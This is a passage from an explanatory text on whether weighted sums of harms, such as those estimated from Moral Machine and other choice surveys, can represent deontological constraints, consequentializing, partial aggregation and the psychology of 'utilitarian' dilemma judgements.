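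### Thresholds and absolute bans

Take the constraint that forbids the surgeon to kill one visitor for the sake of five patients. The invented weights from earlier were −2 for a death, −0.4 for a serious injury and −0.02 for a minor one. With only those weights, the surgeon should kill, because one death totals −2 and five deaths total −10. To represent the constraint, we can add a feature, "the agent kills", with a weight of −7. If n patients need organs, the totals are:

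Kill the visitor: −2 − 7 = −9

Let the patients die: −2n

With four patients, letting them die totals −8 and is the better option. With five, the standard case, it totals −10, and the surgeon should kill. The extra weight of −7 therefore creates a constraint against killing one person to save two, three or four, but the constraint has a threshold. If a death counts for −d and a killing for an extra −k, killing one person to save n becomes the better option when n is greater than 1 + k/d. Raising k from 7 to 7,000 moves the threshold to 3,502 patients, and no finite k removes it.

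Some deontologists accept thresholds. They think it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but not to save a city. A finite weight suits them better, but with the weights above, 23 serious injuries or 451 minor ones also outweigh the killing, because the sum measures every harm on a single scale. Someone who would kill an innocent person to save a city may not be willing to do it to prevent 451 sprained wrists.

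An absolute ban needs something stronger than a finite weight. We could give killing an infinite weight, but then the sum could not rank options that all involve killing, because killing one person and killing five would both total minus infinity. Lexical priority avoids this by ranking considerations so that no amount of a lower one can outweigh a higher one, just as the second letters of two words affect their order in a dictionary only when the first letters match. We would first compare the number of killings, and compare the weighted sum of everything else only if the options tie. The fixed rule in the ethical goal function, which puts avoiding grave harm before all other attributes, is a lexical priority.

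Lexical priority is hard to apply when people act under risk. If avoiding any chance of killing takes priority over everything else, nobody may drive a patient to hospital, because almost every car journey carries a tiny chance of killing someone. If the priority applies only when the death is certain, a person may take a 99% risk of killing someone for a trivial benefit. An absolutist has to set a threshold between these extremes and explain why other considerations can outweigh a risk just below it but not one just above it.

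Choices in a survey cannot distinguish an absolute ban from a large finite weight. If no question mentions more than ten deaths, a respondent who gives a single killing an extra weight of −19 will never choose to kill, and neither will one who thinks killing is always forbidden. Fitting a logit model does not help. When a respondent never chooses to kill, every increase in the penalty fits the answers slightly better, so the best estimate is infinite and the software stops at some large, arbitrary number. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* that rates of exchange between lives and money are not meaningful for people who always save as many lives as possible, whatever the cost.

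### Whose killing, and when?

We also need to say more exactly what the weight of −7 applies to. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) discusses a case from Robert Nozick in which someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. Most people who believe in a constraint against killing think that you must refuse, even though there will then be two killings instead of one. A harder case involves only one killer, a man who has poisoned two people, regrets it, and can save them only by killing a third person for an organ. He will have killed two people if he refuses and one if he goes ahead. Many deontologists think that he must also refuse.

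The table shows the totals when the weight of −7 applies to three different features.

| Feature with the weight of −7 | Agent kills one | Agent refuses, and someone else kills two | Agent refuses, and the agent's own poison kills two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A killing takes place | −9 | −18 | −18 |
| The agent kills | −9 | −4 | −18 |
| The agent kills by what they do now | −9 | −4 | −4 |

With the first feature, killing scores higher than not killing in both cases, because the sum counts killings as bad events to be minimised. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". With the second feature, the sum matches the deontologist's verdict when someone else is the killer, but killing a third person still scores higher for the poisoner. Only the third feature gives the deontologist's verdict in both cases.

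The sum can therefore represent the constraint, up to its threshold, if the weight is tied to a particular agent at a particular time. But then an outcome no longer has one total. The visitor's death counts for −9 when the surgeon who would kill him assesses it, and for −2 when a nurse in the next room does. A choice experiment that estimates a single weight for each feature of an outcome does not allow for this variation. In the study by Gros and colleagues, the automated vehicle was always the agent, and no attribute recorded whether it caused a harm or failed to prevent one. The estimated weights therefore cannot express a constraint against doing harm, even if the participants believed strongly in one.

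### Where addition fails

In a weighted sum, a feature contributes the same amount whatever else is true of the case. In a 1988 paper, *The Additive Fallacy*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that moral philosophers often make this assumption without noticing. To find out whether a factor matters, they compare two cases that differ in nothing else. If killing seems no worse than letting die in one such pair, they conclude that the difference doesn't matter in itself. Kagan objected that this conclusion follows only if each factor adds a fixed amount to an act's moral status, and that factors could combine in other ways, such as by multiplying.

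Self-defence makes the assumption look doubtful. If a man is trying to murder me near a cliff, it seems to matter little whether I push him over the edge or say nothing as he backs towards it. But with a fixed weight for killing, pushing him must be 7 points worse than saying nothing, just as it would be if he were a harmless passer-by.

Consent causes a different problem for a weighted sum, because it removes an objection to an act without supplying a reason to perform it. Cutting someone open is normally a grave wrong, but a surgeon may do it with the patient's consent. Suppose we give cutting a weight of −5 and consent a weight of +5, so that they cancel out. Consent also makes it acceptable to borrow a neighbour's car. If taking the car has a weight of −1, then taking it with permission totals +4, which makes borrowing the car better than leaving it alone merely because the neighbour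 agreed.

Dietrich and List state the assumption precisely. They call a theory atomistic if adding the same new property to two sets of properties never changes which set outweighs the other, and holistic otherwise. Every weighted sum is atomistic, because the added property contributes equally to both totals and cancels out.

A researcher can represent consent or self-defence by adding a feature for a combination, such as "cutting without consent", and estimating a separate weight for it. But even a simple list of features can produce many combinations. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports that such a list produces more than 11,000 combinations of three for the Moral Machine. The researcher has to decide which of them are morally relevant, and people's choices alone are a poor guide when each combination occurs only a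 few times.

Some verdicts depend on what else is available. Dietrich and List take an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest may not take the largest slice of cake. When there is a large, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take either the medium or the small one. When there are only the medium and the small slice, the medium one is the largest, so only the small one is permissible. If each slice has a fixed total, no set of numbers fits both cases, because the medium and small slices must tie in the first and the small one must be higher in the second. The logit model has the same difficulty with probabilities, because it implies that the ratio of the chance of choosing the medium slice to the chance of choosing the small one is the same whether or not there is a large slice.

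Ordinary morality also gives people some freedom, which a single sum has trouble representing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes someone who owns two painkillers and needs both to relieve a moderate pain, while two strangers in similar pain need only one each. It seems permissible to keep the tablets or to give them away. If relieving one person's pain is worth one point, giving them away totals 2 and keeping them totals 1, so the owner must give them away. Doubling the weight on the owner's pain would make the options tie, and both would be permissible. But if the tablets could also help a third stranger, the owner would again have to give them away.

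One solution is to use two sums. The first counts the owner's pain ten times, so keeping the tablets totals 10 and giving them away totals 2. The second leaves the owner out, so keeping them totals 0 and giving them away still totals 2. An act is wrong only if some alternative has a higher total on both sums, so both options are permissible. This works, but it requires two weight vectors, and we can't tell from a list of choices why there should be two.

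Finally, the rule of choosing the highest total always leaves at least one permissible option. Some philosophers believe in moral dilemmas, in which everything a person can do is wrong. Dietrich and List construct a theory that allows for such dilemmas, using Bernard Williams's story of Jim. An army captain will kill ten prisoners unless Jim shoots one of them himself, in which case he will spare the other nine. The theory forbids Jim to shoot, and would forbid killing even if all his options involved it. We could allow for dilemmas by making an option permissible only if its total is above some cut-off, such as −5. But choices between two options depend only on the difference between their totals, so they cannot show where the cut-off is.

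### Consequentializing, and its limits

Several of these repairs added "the agent kills" or "without consent" to the description of the outcome so that the sum gave the desired verdict. Philosophers call the general strategy consequentializing, which means restating a non-consequentialist theory as a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts. In 1993, James Dreier described the method as taking whatever features of an act a theory considers relevant and building them into the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, Dreier gives promise-breaking "a lexically prior negative weight".

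Philosophers have different reasons for consequentializing a moral theory, or restating it as a ranking of outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douglas Portmore is drawn to the consequentialist idea that people may always bring about the outcome they have most reason to prefer, and he hopes to reconcile it with common moral opinion. Dreier has nearly the opposite aim. He argues that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is unimportant, because a theory and its consequentialist counterpart differ no more than the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar's purpose is practical, since a ranking of outcomes lets him use decision theory to work out what a deontologist should do when the facts are uncertain. People who want to build moral weights into a machine have a similar purpose, and they need not believe that the ranking explains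 anything.

The most common approach is to let the ranking differ from one agent to another. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise only by breaking one of his own. Other things being equal, two broken promises are worse than one, so a bystander who ranks the outcomes impartially will prefer that Abe break his. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he may rank the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs.

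Brown asks whether the strategy always succeeds. For him, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of outcomes such that the permissible options are always the highest-ranked ones available. He proves that a theory's verdicts fit such a ranking if, and only if, they meet three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality:* if two people face the same set of outcomes, the same ones are permissible for both.
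- *No moral dilemmas:* every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- *Dominance:* if x is permissible and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

A single ranking clearly meets these conditions. To prove the converse, Brown builds the ranking out of pairs. He counts y as at least as good as x if y is permissible when x and y are the only options. Since there are no dilemmas, every pair is ranked. He still has to show that if y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y, then z is at least as good as x.

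Suppose this happened. Only x would be permissible in a choice between x and z, so by dominance z is wrong when all three options are available. If y were permissible among the three, dominance would make z wrong in a choice between y and z, but we assumed that z is permissible there. So y is also wrong. The same reasoning shows that x is wrong, because otherwise y would be wrong in a choice between x and y. All three options are then wrong, which contradicts the condition that there are no dilemmas.

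A weighted sum with a fixed list of features gives each outcome one number, so its verdicts always meet the three conditions. No such sum can therefore express a theory that Brown excludes from consequentialism. The constraint in Nozick's case violates agent neutrality, since what you must not do to prevent my killings differs from what I must not do to prevent yours. Absolute bans violate the second condition if they can conflict. The rule about the cake violates dominance, and so does the view that people may settle for a good enough outcome. Suppose an option is permissible if it produces at least 80% as much welfare as every alternative. With options worth 80, 100 and 120, the one worth 80 is wrong and the one worth 100 is permissible. If we replace the 120 with 60, both are permissible.

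Defenders of consequentializing can reject the theories that cause trouble, as Dreier does with dilemmas, which he considers implausible. They can also relax the definition of a ranking. Martin Peterson allows cycles, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, so that something better is always available and every option is wrong. That would accommodate dilemmas, but no weighted sum can produce a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. Finally, they can let the value of an outcome depend on who is choosing or on what else is available. Brown objects that there is then no longer a single good that everyone ought to maximize. The dispute is partly about the word "consequentialism", as Brown half concedes when he says that no definition of it is uniquely correct. He still welcomes limits on what consequentialism can accommodate,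 since a theory compatible with every possible verdict would be empty.

Describing the options in more detail can remove the limits altogether. A medium slice beside a large one and a medium slice beside a small one can count as two different options with two different totals. Dietrich and List show that if the description of each option includes the whole situation, every option occurs only once, and a ranking can reproduce any verdicts. But they point out that such a ranking is a cumbersome list of the verdicts. Similarly, a researcher who gave every option in every question its own weight would fit the answers perfectly, but the weights would not help predict the answer to the next question.

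A richer description can be informative, however, but only if we can apply its new feature to cases that we did not use to invent it. "The largest slice on the table" explains what is wrong with taking the medium slice in the second case, and we can also use it to judge choices between sandwiches. "The agent kills by what they do now" passes this test because it covers surgeons, poisoners and soldiers, while "being option A in question 17" fails because it applies to only one question.

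In *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, Hurley thinks the difficulty already arises for the theories of Aristotle and Kant, because he reads both philosophers as judging acts partly by people's reasons for performing them. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee as a virtuous customer would, but for different reasons. A ranking of outcomes that ignores those reasons cannot reproduce the judgement that only the customer acts as duty requires, and Hurley argues that a ranking that includes them only repeats the original theory. Many philosophers would reply that the gangster's motives make him a bad person but do not make the payment wrong. But if Hurley is right, a survey that describes deaths, injuries and lawbreaking leaves out some of what a Kantian needs to know to judge an act at all.

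### Are the weights consequentialist, then?

A weighted sum has the form that Brown's definition of consequentialism requires, but it need not measure the value of outcomes, so someone whose choices fit a sum may not be a consequentialist. Agrawal and colleagues use philosophical names for three models of the Moral Machine choices. The "Utilitarian" model gives a weight to each type of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog. The "Deontological" model gives weights to two principles, which penalize saving a group if the car must swerve to do so or if the group is crossing illegally. The "Hybrid" model contains both lists. The three models correctly predicted 71.9%, 63.0% and 75.6%, respectively, of the choices that the researchers had not used for estimation.

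All three are weighted sums and differ only in which features they include. The penalty for swerving is finite, so enough extra lives can outweigh it, which an absolute deontological constraint would not allow. The utilitarian label is no more accurate, because utilitarians count equal welfare equally, whoever has it, while a separate weight for each type of character allows an executive to count for more than a homeless man. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a shorter version of the study, also reports a model with one weight for all people and another for all animals. This model is closer to utilitarianism, but it predicted only 63.0% of the choices, compared with 73.2% for the model with separate weights. The gap is partly due to the study's design, because many of the dilemmas had equal numbers of people on both sides, and the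 simpler model could only guess in those cases.

A weight on legality or blame is equally ambiguous, because the same weight is compatible with three views. One person may count lawbreaking against an option because lawbreaking tends to endanger people, which any consequentialist can accept. Another may think a person who crosses on red has given up a claim to protection, which is a deontological idea about rights. A third may think a world with more lawbreaking is worse. Consequentialists can accept that too, since many now count the act itself as part of its outcome.

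Consequentialists don't have to add up values either. Brown deliberately leaves addition out of his definition, citing G. E. Moore's warning that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Two things that are each good may be worse in combination. Consequentialists can also believe in lexical priority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill thought that no quantity of lower pleasures could be as good as a sufficient quantity of higher ones. This is a ranking of outcomes, but no finite weights can represent it.

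A 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi seems to connect weighted sums to utilitarianism more directly. Harsanyi assumed that each member of a society has preferences between risky prospects that are consistent enough to be represented by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. He assumed the same about society's preferences, and also that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. It follows that a weighted sum of the members' utilities represents society's preferences. Harsanyi took this to support utilitarianism.

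Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem is about representing preferences, and the economist John Weymark later defended and developed the objection. Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that describe how people choose between gambles. The theorem does not show that these numbers measure how well off people are.

A society can maximize a sum of utilities without being utilitarian. Suppose everyone is indifferent between 25 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of 100 units or none. We can represent these preferences by taking the square root of welfare as each person's utility, since the certain option then has a utility of 5 and the gamble has an average utility of 5. If society adds up these utilities with equal weights, it will prefer an outcome in which two people have 36 units each, with a sum of 12, to one in which one person has 100 and the other has none, with a sum of 10. A utilitarian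 would choose the second outcome, because it contains 100 units of welfare and the first contains only 72.

Harsanyi replied that people's willingness to take risks reflects how much the results matter to them, so his utilities do measure something morally important. That may be true, but it is a separate claim about welfare that the theorem does not establish. There is even less reason to read estimated trade-off weights this way, because they describe choices between other people's deaths and injuries, not the preferences of those who would suffer them.

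### Many small harms and one death

Many deontologists, and some consequentialists, find it hard to accept that enough small harms can add up to outweigh a death. Kneer and Viehoff compare two cases in *Partial Aggregation*. In the first, we can save either one person from death or 1,000 people from paraplegia, and it seems right to save the 1,000. In the second, the choice is between saving one person from death and sparing a very large number of people a short, mild migraine. Many philosophers think we should save the life, however many migraines there are.

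If a migraine has any weight, enough migraines will outweigh a death. If we set the weight to zero, it no longer matters whether we cure one migraine or a million when nothing else is at stake. We could let each additional migraine count for less than the one before, so that their total never reaches the weight of a death. But then the last patients in a very large group would count for almost nothing, even if the only alternative was to cure a single migraine elsewhere.

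Views that accept both verdicts are called partially aggregative, or limited-aggregation, views. Kneer and Viehoff trace them to Thomas Scanlon and Frances Kamm, and take Alex Voorhoeve's account as their main example. On that account, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength. When the competing claim is to be saved from death, claims to be saved from paraplegia are relevant, so we add them up, but we ignore claims to be spared a migraine because they are not relevant. We would add up the migraines if they competed only with other minor complaints.

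This account still uses a weighted sum, but what enters the sum depends on the alternatives. Dietrich and List give an example with three options: saving one young person from a terminal illness, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one. Many people would choose the 10,000 over the one, the billions over the 10,000, and the one over the billions. Fixed totals cannot produce this circle. Dietrich and List account for these choices with a consistent theory by adding a property they call disrespect. An option has this property if someone would lose very much more from it than any individual would lose from the alternative. Suppose the three options are worth 5, 10 and 15 points, and disrespect subtracts 20. Helping the billions is then worth 15 points when the alternative is to help the 10,000, but −5 when the alternative is to save the one.

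Supporters of plain addition have good replies. Patrick Tomlin has shown that the filter can produce strange results in mixed groups. Suppose we can save either one dying person or ten people from severe impairments, and the ten have a slightly stronger case. Now we add one mildly impaired person to the first group and a billion mildly impaired people to the second. The billion claims are irrelevant because they compete with a death. The one added to the first group competes only with severe impairments, so it can be relevant and tip the balance toward that group, even though we added a billion such claims to the other. A weighted sum would never switch sides this way. Critics also complain that limited-aggregation views are too vague to guide policy, since they do not specify which harms are relevant to which, or how many cases of paraplegia outweigh a death.

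Whichever view is right, additive weights will misdescribe people who hold the limited view. In three experiments with 383 participants, Kneer and Viehoff found that both judgements, adding up in the first kind of case and refusing to in the second, are widespread. They also tested an explanation of where the line falls from Voorhoeve, its best-known defender. He holds that a harm is relevant to someone's death if we would be allowed to let that person die to avoid suffering the harm ourselves. Participants' answers about how far they could favour themselves did not correlate significantly with their answers about which harms were relevant, so people seem to draw the line, but perhaps not for Voorhoeve's reason.

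### Do people's choices add up?

The Moral Machine data set is large enough to search directly for choices that a weighted sum fails to predict. Agrawal and colleagues compared the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn any pattern in the data, including combinations of features. They then examined the choices that the network predicted and the sum did not, to find what the sum was missing.

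In one dilemma, a car can either kill a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally or swerve and kill a cat that is crossing legally. The weighted sum predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, but 78% did. Its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally were reasonable on average, but together they outweighed the difference between a human and a cat. People apparently did not add up the factors this way when choosing between a person and an animal. But in a follow-up experiment, participants saved criminals over dogs 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they saved other people over dogs.

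Another follow-up tested whether adding the same thing to both sides leaves a choice unchanged, as it must in a sum. Participants chose between a child and an old person, and between the same two with an adult added to each side. When the child's side was crossing legally, or there was no signal, the extra adults generally made little difference. When the child's side was crossing illegally, participants were less willing to save that side if it included an adult. The researchers had announced in advance which comparisons they expected to show a difference. Three of those four differences were statistically significant, and seven of the other eight comparisons showed no difference, as predicted.

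Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking the law because children do not fully understand what they are doing, but do not excuse a group that includes an adult. There was little sign that an extra adult also counted against the old person's side when that side was breaking the law, as we would expect if participants had simply judged two lawbreakers to be worse than one. The result looks like a moral distinction that separate weights for age and legality cannot express.

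These failures have little effect on overall accuracy. Four rounds of added features and combinations raised the model's accuracy only from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the neural network's. A researcher who wants to forecast choices can reasonably conclude that addition is good enough. Average accuracy is less reassuring for someone who wants to read the weights as a moral theory. The sum was off by nearly 40 percentage points in the case of the pregnant woman and the cat, because two minor considerations combined against a major one. Moral theories differ most in cases like this, so the sum's accuracy in other cases matters little.

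Trade-offs between lives and money provide a different test. Chorus and colleagues added a penalty to the logit model for trades that people consider taboo, and Smeele and colleagues later applied the idea to two Dutch surveys, one about health insurance and one about organ transplants. The penalty applies to an option that saves money but loses lives compared with another option. Spending money to save lives is not taboo, so it is not penalized. Both surveys showed an aversion to taboo trades, though it was strong in some groups of respondents and absent in others.

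In one survey, the amount people appeared willing to pay to save an additional patient was about 3.5 times higher in the ordinary model than in the model with the penalty. The ordinary model can represent a refusal to give up lives for lower premiums only as a higher value on each life. The model with the penalty treats part of the refusal as a dislike of the trade itself. Someone reading the ordinary weights would therefore have mistaken an objection to the trade for a very high value on each life.

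Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, examined values that people say they would not trade for anything, especially money. They proposed that such values come from deontological rules about what one may do. People who treated a value as protected tended to think that destroying a little was as wrong as destroying a lot. They also tended to care about their own part in the damage, and not only about whether it happened. Both tendencies conflict with an ordinary weighted sum, in which a larger loss counts for more and a loss counts the same whoever causes it. Some of these people might give way if the benefit were large enough, and may say "never" because they have not imagined such a case.

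The taboo penalty captures part of this attitude, because it is the same whether an option gives up one life or ten. But it is still finite. Suppose a life is worth 1 point, a one-euro cut in monthly premiums is worth 0.1, and the penalty is 3. A respondent with these weights would give up one life for any cut above 40 euros, and ten lives for any cut above 130. Someone with a protected value would say that no cut is large enough.

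## Do people who choose alike hold the same moral theory?

Respondents with a large finite weight can answer a survey exactly like those with an absolute ban, though a researcher could distinguish them with further questions. If the researcher asked every possible question, they would learn which options a person thinks permissible in every situation. That is the complete deontic content of the person's moral theory, but it would not settle which theory the person holds.

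### Different reasons, same verdicts

Dietrich and List show why by dividing a moral theory into two parts. One part specifies which properties of the options matter in a given context, and the other specifies how sets of those properties weigh against each other. They call the pair a reasons structure. To get a verdict from it, we list the properties of each available option that matter and compare the lists. An option is permissible if its list outweighs or ties with the list of every available option. In symbols, option x is permissible in context K if

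N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every available option y

Here N(x, K) is the set of x's properties that matter in K, and ⊵ means "outweighs or ties with". For a utilitarian, the only property that matters is the total welfare an option produces, and a larger total outweighs a smaller one.

The invented weights from earlier, −2 for a death and −0.4 for a serious injury, fit at least two reasons structures. One person may think that deaths and serious injuries matter separately, and that a death is as bad as five injuries. Another may think that only lost welfare matters, and that a death happens to take away five times as much welfare as a serious injury. They will agree about every accident in which that ratio holds. They could disagree if the person who would die had only days to live, because the second person would then count the death for less.

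Other theories agree in every possible case. Dietrich and List's example is ethical egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own interests. Suppose Ann and Bob can each choose between two outcomes. In the first, Ann has 7 units of welfare and Bob has 3, and in the second, Ann has 4 and Bob has 9. An egoist will say that Ann should choose the first and Bob the second. We can explain this by saying that different things matter for different people: Ann's welfare when Ann chooses, and Bob's when Bob chooses. Or we can say that the same thing matters for everyone, namely the welfare of whoever is choosing.

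These explanations lead to the same verdict in every possible case, but Dietrich and List classify them differently. They call a theory consequentialist if only properties of the options themselves matter. "Ann's welfare is 7" is such a property, but "the chooser's welfare is 7" is not, because whether it is true depends on who is choosing. So even with a complete record of an egoist's choices, we could not tell whether the egoist is a consequentialist in this sense.

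The example illustrates a general result. If a theory has a reasons structure in which different properties matter in different contexts, another structure gives the same verdicts using properties that matter in every context. The descriptions of those properties may have to refer to the context, as "the chooser's welfare" does. With few exceptions, a theory whose weighing changes between contexts can likewise be matched by one whose weighing stays the same. So if someone's trade-off weights shift with the stakes, their choices alone cannot show whether they apply different standards to grave and minor harms or one standard that takes the gravity of the harm into account.

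Some differences between theories do affect their verdicts. If we hold the descriptions of the options fixed, no theory that is consequentialist in Dietrich and List's sense can reproduce the rule against taking the largest slice of cake, so someone who always follows that rule is not acting on such a theory. Knowing all of a person's choices can therefore rule out many theories, but several will usually still fit.

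Dietrich and List compare this to a problem in the philosophy of science associated with W. V. Quine. Two scientific theories can fit all the same observations and still disagree about the unobservable things that explain them. Some philosophers think it matters little which theory we accept, because the point of a scientific theory is to fit the observations. Others think at most one of the theories can be true.

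### Does the difference matter?

Moral philosophers are similarly divided. Dreier calls a theory and its consequentialist counterpart "notational variants" and compares them to Celsius and Fahrenheit. Schroeder writes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that Dreier's argument depends on the Extensionality Thesis, the claim that nothing matters in a moral view except its verdicts. John Rawls insisted that equality helps to make the act that produces it right, but does not make the outcome good. In one example, Dreier imagines an opponent of Rawls who says that equality is a good feature of outcomes and therefore helps to make acts right. Dreier thinks the two would soon realise that they had nothing to disagree about, since equality plays the same part in both their views.

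To extend this to all theories, Dreier borrows Philippa Foot's suggestion that we have no notion of a good state of affairs before we adopt a moral theory. If so, calling one outcome better than another only means that we should choose it, and every theory directs people to the best outcome. The argument works equally well in reverse, and Dreier accepts that every plausible theory is also a version of deontology.

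Portmore disagrees, even though he too wants to restate other theories in consequentialist form. In a passage that Dietrich and List quote, he writes that moral theories "are in the business of specifying what makes acts right". The two doctors agree about patients' records, but on this view they hold different theories because they give different reasons for their silence. Dietrich and List agree with Portmore, and argue that anyone who believes in moral reasons should want a theory to get the reasons right as well as the verdicts.

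A moral theory can lose its reasons when it is restated as a ranking of outcomes. Frances Kamm, whom Schroeder discusses, bases the constraint against killing on people's inviolability, by which she means a status that makes it impermissible to use them in certain ways. We cannot make someone less inviolable, even by wrongly killing them. To restate Kamm's theory as a ranking, we have to give each violation a negative value, which is not the same as valuing the status. The ranking may forbid the same killings, but it leaves out Kamm's explanation of why they are wrong.

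Schroeder also argues that a single ranking hides something deontologists recognise, which is that an act can be wrong even though its outcome is better. An example is the surgeon who kills a visitor to save five patients. A surgeon who kills a visitor out of spite and saves nobody also acts wrongly, so a ranking built to match the verdicts will put both acts below leaving the visitor alone. But a deontologist can believe that the first surgeon made the world better and the second made it worse. A relative of one of the patients might be appalled by what the first surgeon did and still be relieved that five people are alive. That relief would be hard to explain if "better" meant only "to be chosen".

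Dreier could reply that we need one ranking for choosing and another for hoping. That would account for the relative, but it would also concede that a person's moral outlook includes more than a list of permissible choices. Dreier's view is good enough for someone who only wants to copy a person's decisions. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know the person's moral commitments, because on reflection people often stand by a reason, such as that nobody may be used as a spare part, rather than a list of verdicts.

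### Who gives "utilitarian" answers?

Nobody has a complete record of anyone's choices. Psychologists usually have answers to a handful of dilemmas, and in many studies they label people by those answers. The best-known case is the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call the judgement that one should push him "utilitarian".

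In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested whether people who give this answer care more than others about the good of everyone. They ran four online studies in the United States and reported the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear association. In the first study, 194 people answered four footbridge-type dilemmas and rated misconduct at work, such as an executive padding his expenses by about $3,000 a year. Those who gave more "utilitarian" answers were more lenient about the misconduct (0.25) and scored higher on a questionnaire measuring psychopathic traits (0.29).

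A utilitarian might break conventional rules for the sake of the greater good, so the later studies looked for signs of concern for the greater good. In the second, 283 people imagined receiving a $100 bonus and said how much they would give to a charity for people in poor countries. Those who gave more "utilitarian" answers offered slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). They were also somewhat more likely to agree that an action is irrational if it does not serve one's own interests (0.16). In the third, 190 people answered questions based on the writings of utilitarian philosophers, such as whether people in rich countries must help the poor abroad. Agreement with these views had practically no correlation with approving of the sacrifice in the dilemmas (0.01), but a fairly strong one with the size of an imagined donation (0.49).

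Someone may want to maximize welfare but doubt that aid works, so the fourth study, with 232 people, used stories that spelled out which option would do more good, such as saving a peace negotiator instead of one's own mother. Answers to these stories were again unrelated to answers to the footbridge-type dilemmas. Participants could also give away some of a real bonus of up to a dollar, and their donations were unrelated to their answers to either set of dilemmas.

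These correlations do not mean that most people who would push the man are selfish. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation between people, and in the third study psychopathic traits were unrelated to the dilemma answers. Some participants may have been sincere utilitarians, but a researcher could not have identified them by their answers, because an egoist who feels little aversion to harming others could give the same ones.

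*Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a later paper by the same group (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017), divides utilitarian thinking into two components: instrumental harm, a willingness to harm some people when this helps more people, and impartial beneficence, an equal concern for everyone's welfare. Each is measured with its own set of statements. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, a study that used the questionnaire, lists four statements about instrumental harm and five about impartial beneficence. One of the instrumental harm statements permits torturing an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. An impartial beneficence statement requires people to sacrifice a leg if that is the only way to save someone's life in an emergency.

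In the general population, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were independent. People with more empathy tended to score higher on the first and lower on the second. Among moral philosophers, however, the two were closely associated. We would expect this if philosophers hold worked-out theories that link the two attitudes and most other people do not. We may therefore be able to infer something about a philosopher's views on charity from knowing that they would push the man, but we can't do this for the average survey respondent.

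### Consequences, norms and inaction

Researchers can separate some of the possible explanations by altering the cases. In 2013 the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced a method called process dissociation. It combines dilemmas in which harming someone does more good than harm, as in the footbridge case, with similar ones in which it does more harm than good. Someone who cares only about outcomes will accept the harm only in the first kind, while someone who follows a rule against harm will reject it in both.

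The method assumes that concern for outcomes determines a person's answer with probability U. If it does not, a rule against harm determines the answer with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. The chances of rejecting the harm are therefore:

Harm does more good: (1 − U) × D

Harm does less good: U + (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the upper line from the lower one gives U, and dividing the upper line by 1 − U gives D.

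Three hypothetical people, Anna, Ben and Clara, all reject the harm 40% of the time when it does more good. A standard study would count them as equally utilitarian. When the harm does less good, Anna rejects it 90% of the time, while Ben and Clara still reject it 40% of the time. Anna's U is then 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her D is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For Ben and Clara, U is 0 and D is 0.4. Anna cares more than they do about both outcomes and the rule. The standard dilemmas don't reveal this because the two concerns favor opposite answers in them.

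Ben and Clara may still differ. Rejecting the harm in these dilemmas means doing nothing, and *To kill or not to kill* points out that some people may do nothing only because they do not want to get involved. In 2017 Gawronski and colleagues published the CNI model to separate this tendency from respect for a rule. They added dilemmas in which a moral norm requires someone to act.

*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes a hospital director who must decide what to do about a student with a rare virus. In one version, the director can stop the virus from spreading by giving the student a drug that will kill her because of an immune deficiency. A norm against killing forbids this. In the other, the student will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, which might spread the virus. A norm of care requires the director to act. In each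 version, the virus either is deadly to children and old people or causes severe stomach cramps. The four resulting dilemmas differ in what the norm demands and in whether acting does more good than harm.

The model has three parameters. C is the probability that the balance of good and harm determines the answer. N is the probability that the norm determines it if the balance does not. I is the probability of choosing inaction if neither does. The table shows how often Anna, Ben and Clara would act, given the invented parameter values in its top row.

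| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, N and I | 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.4 |
| Norm forbids acting; acting does more good | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Norm forbids acting; acting does more harm | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Norm requires acting; acting does more good | 90% | 85% | 60% |
| Norm requires acting; acting does more harm | 40% | 85% | 60% |

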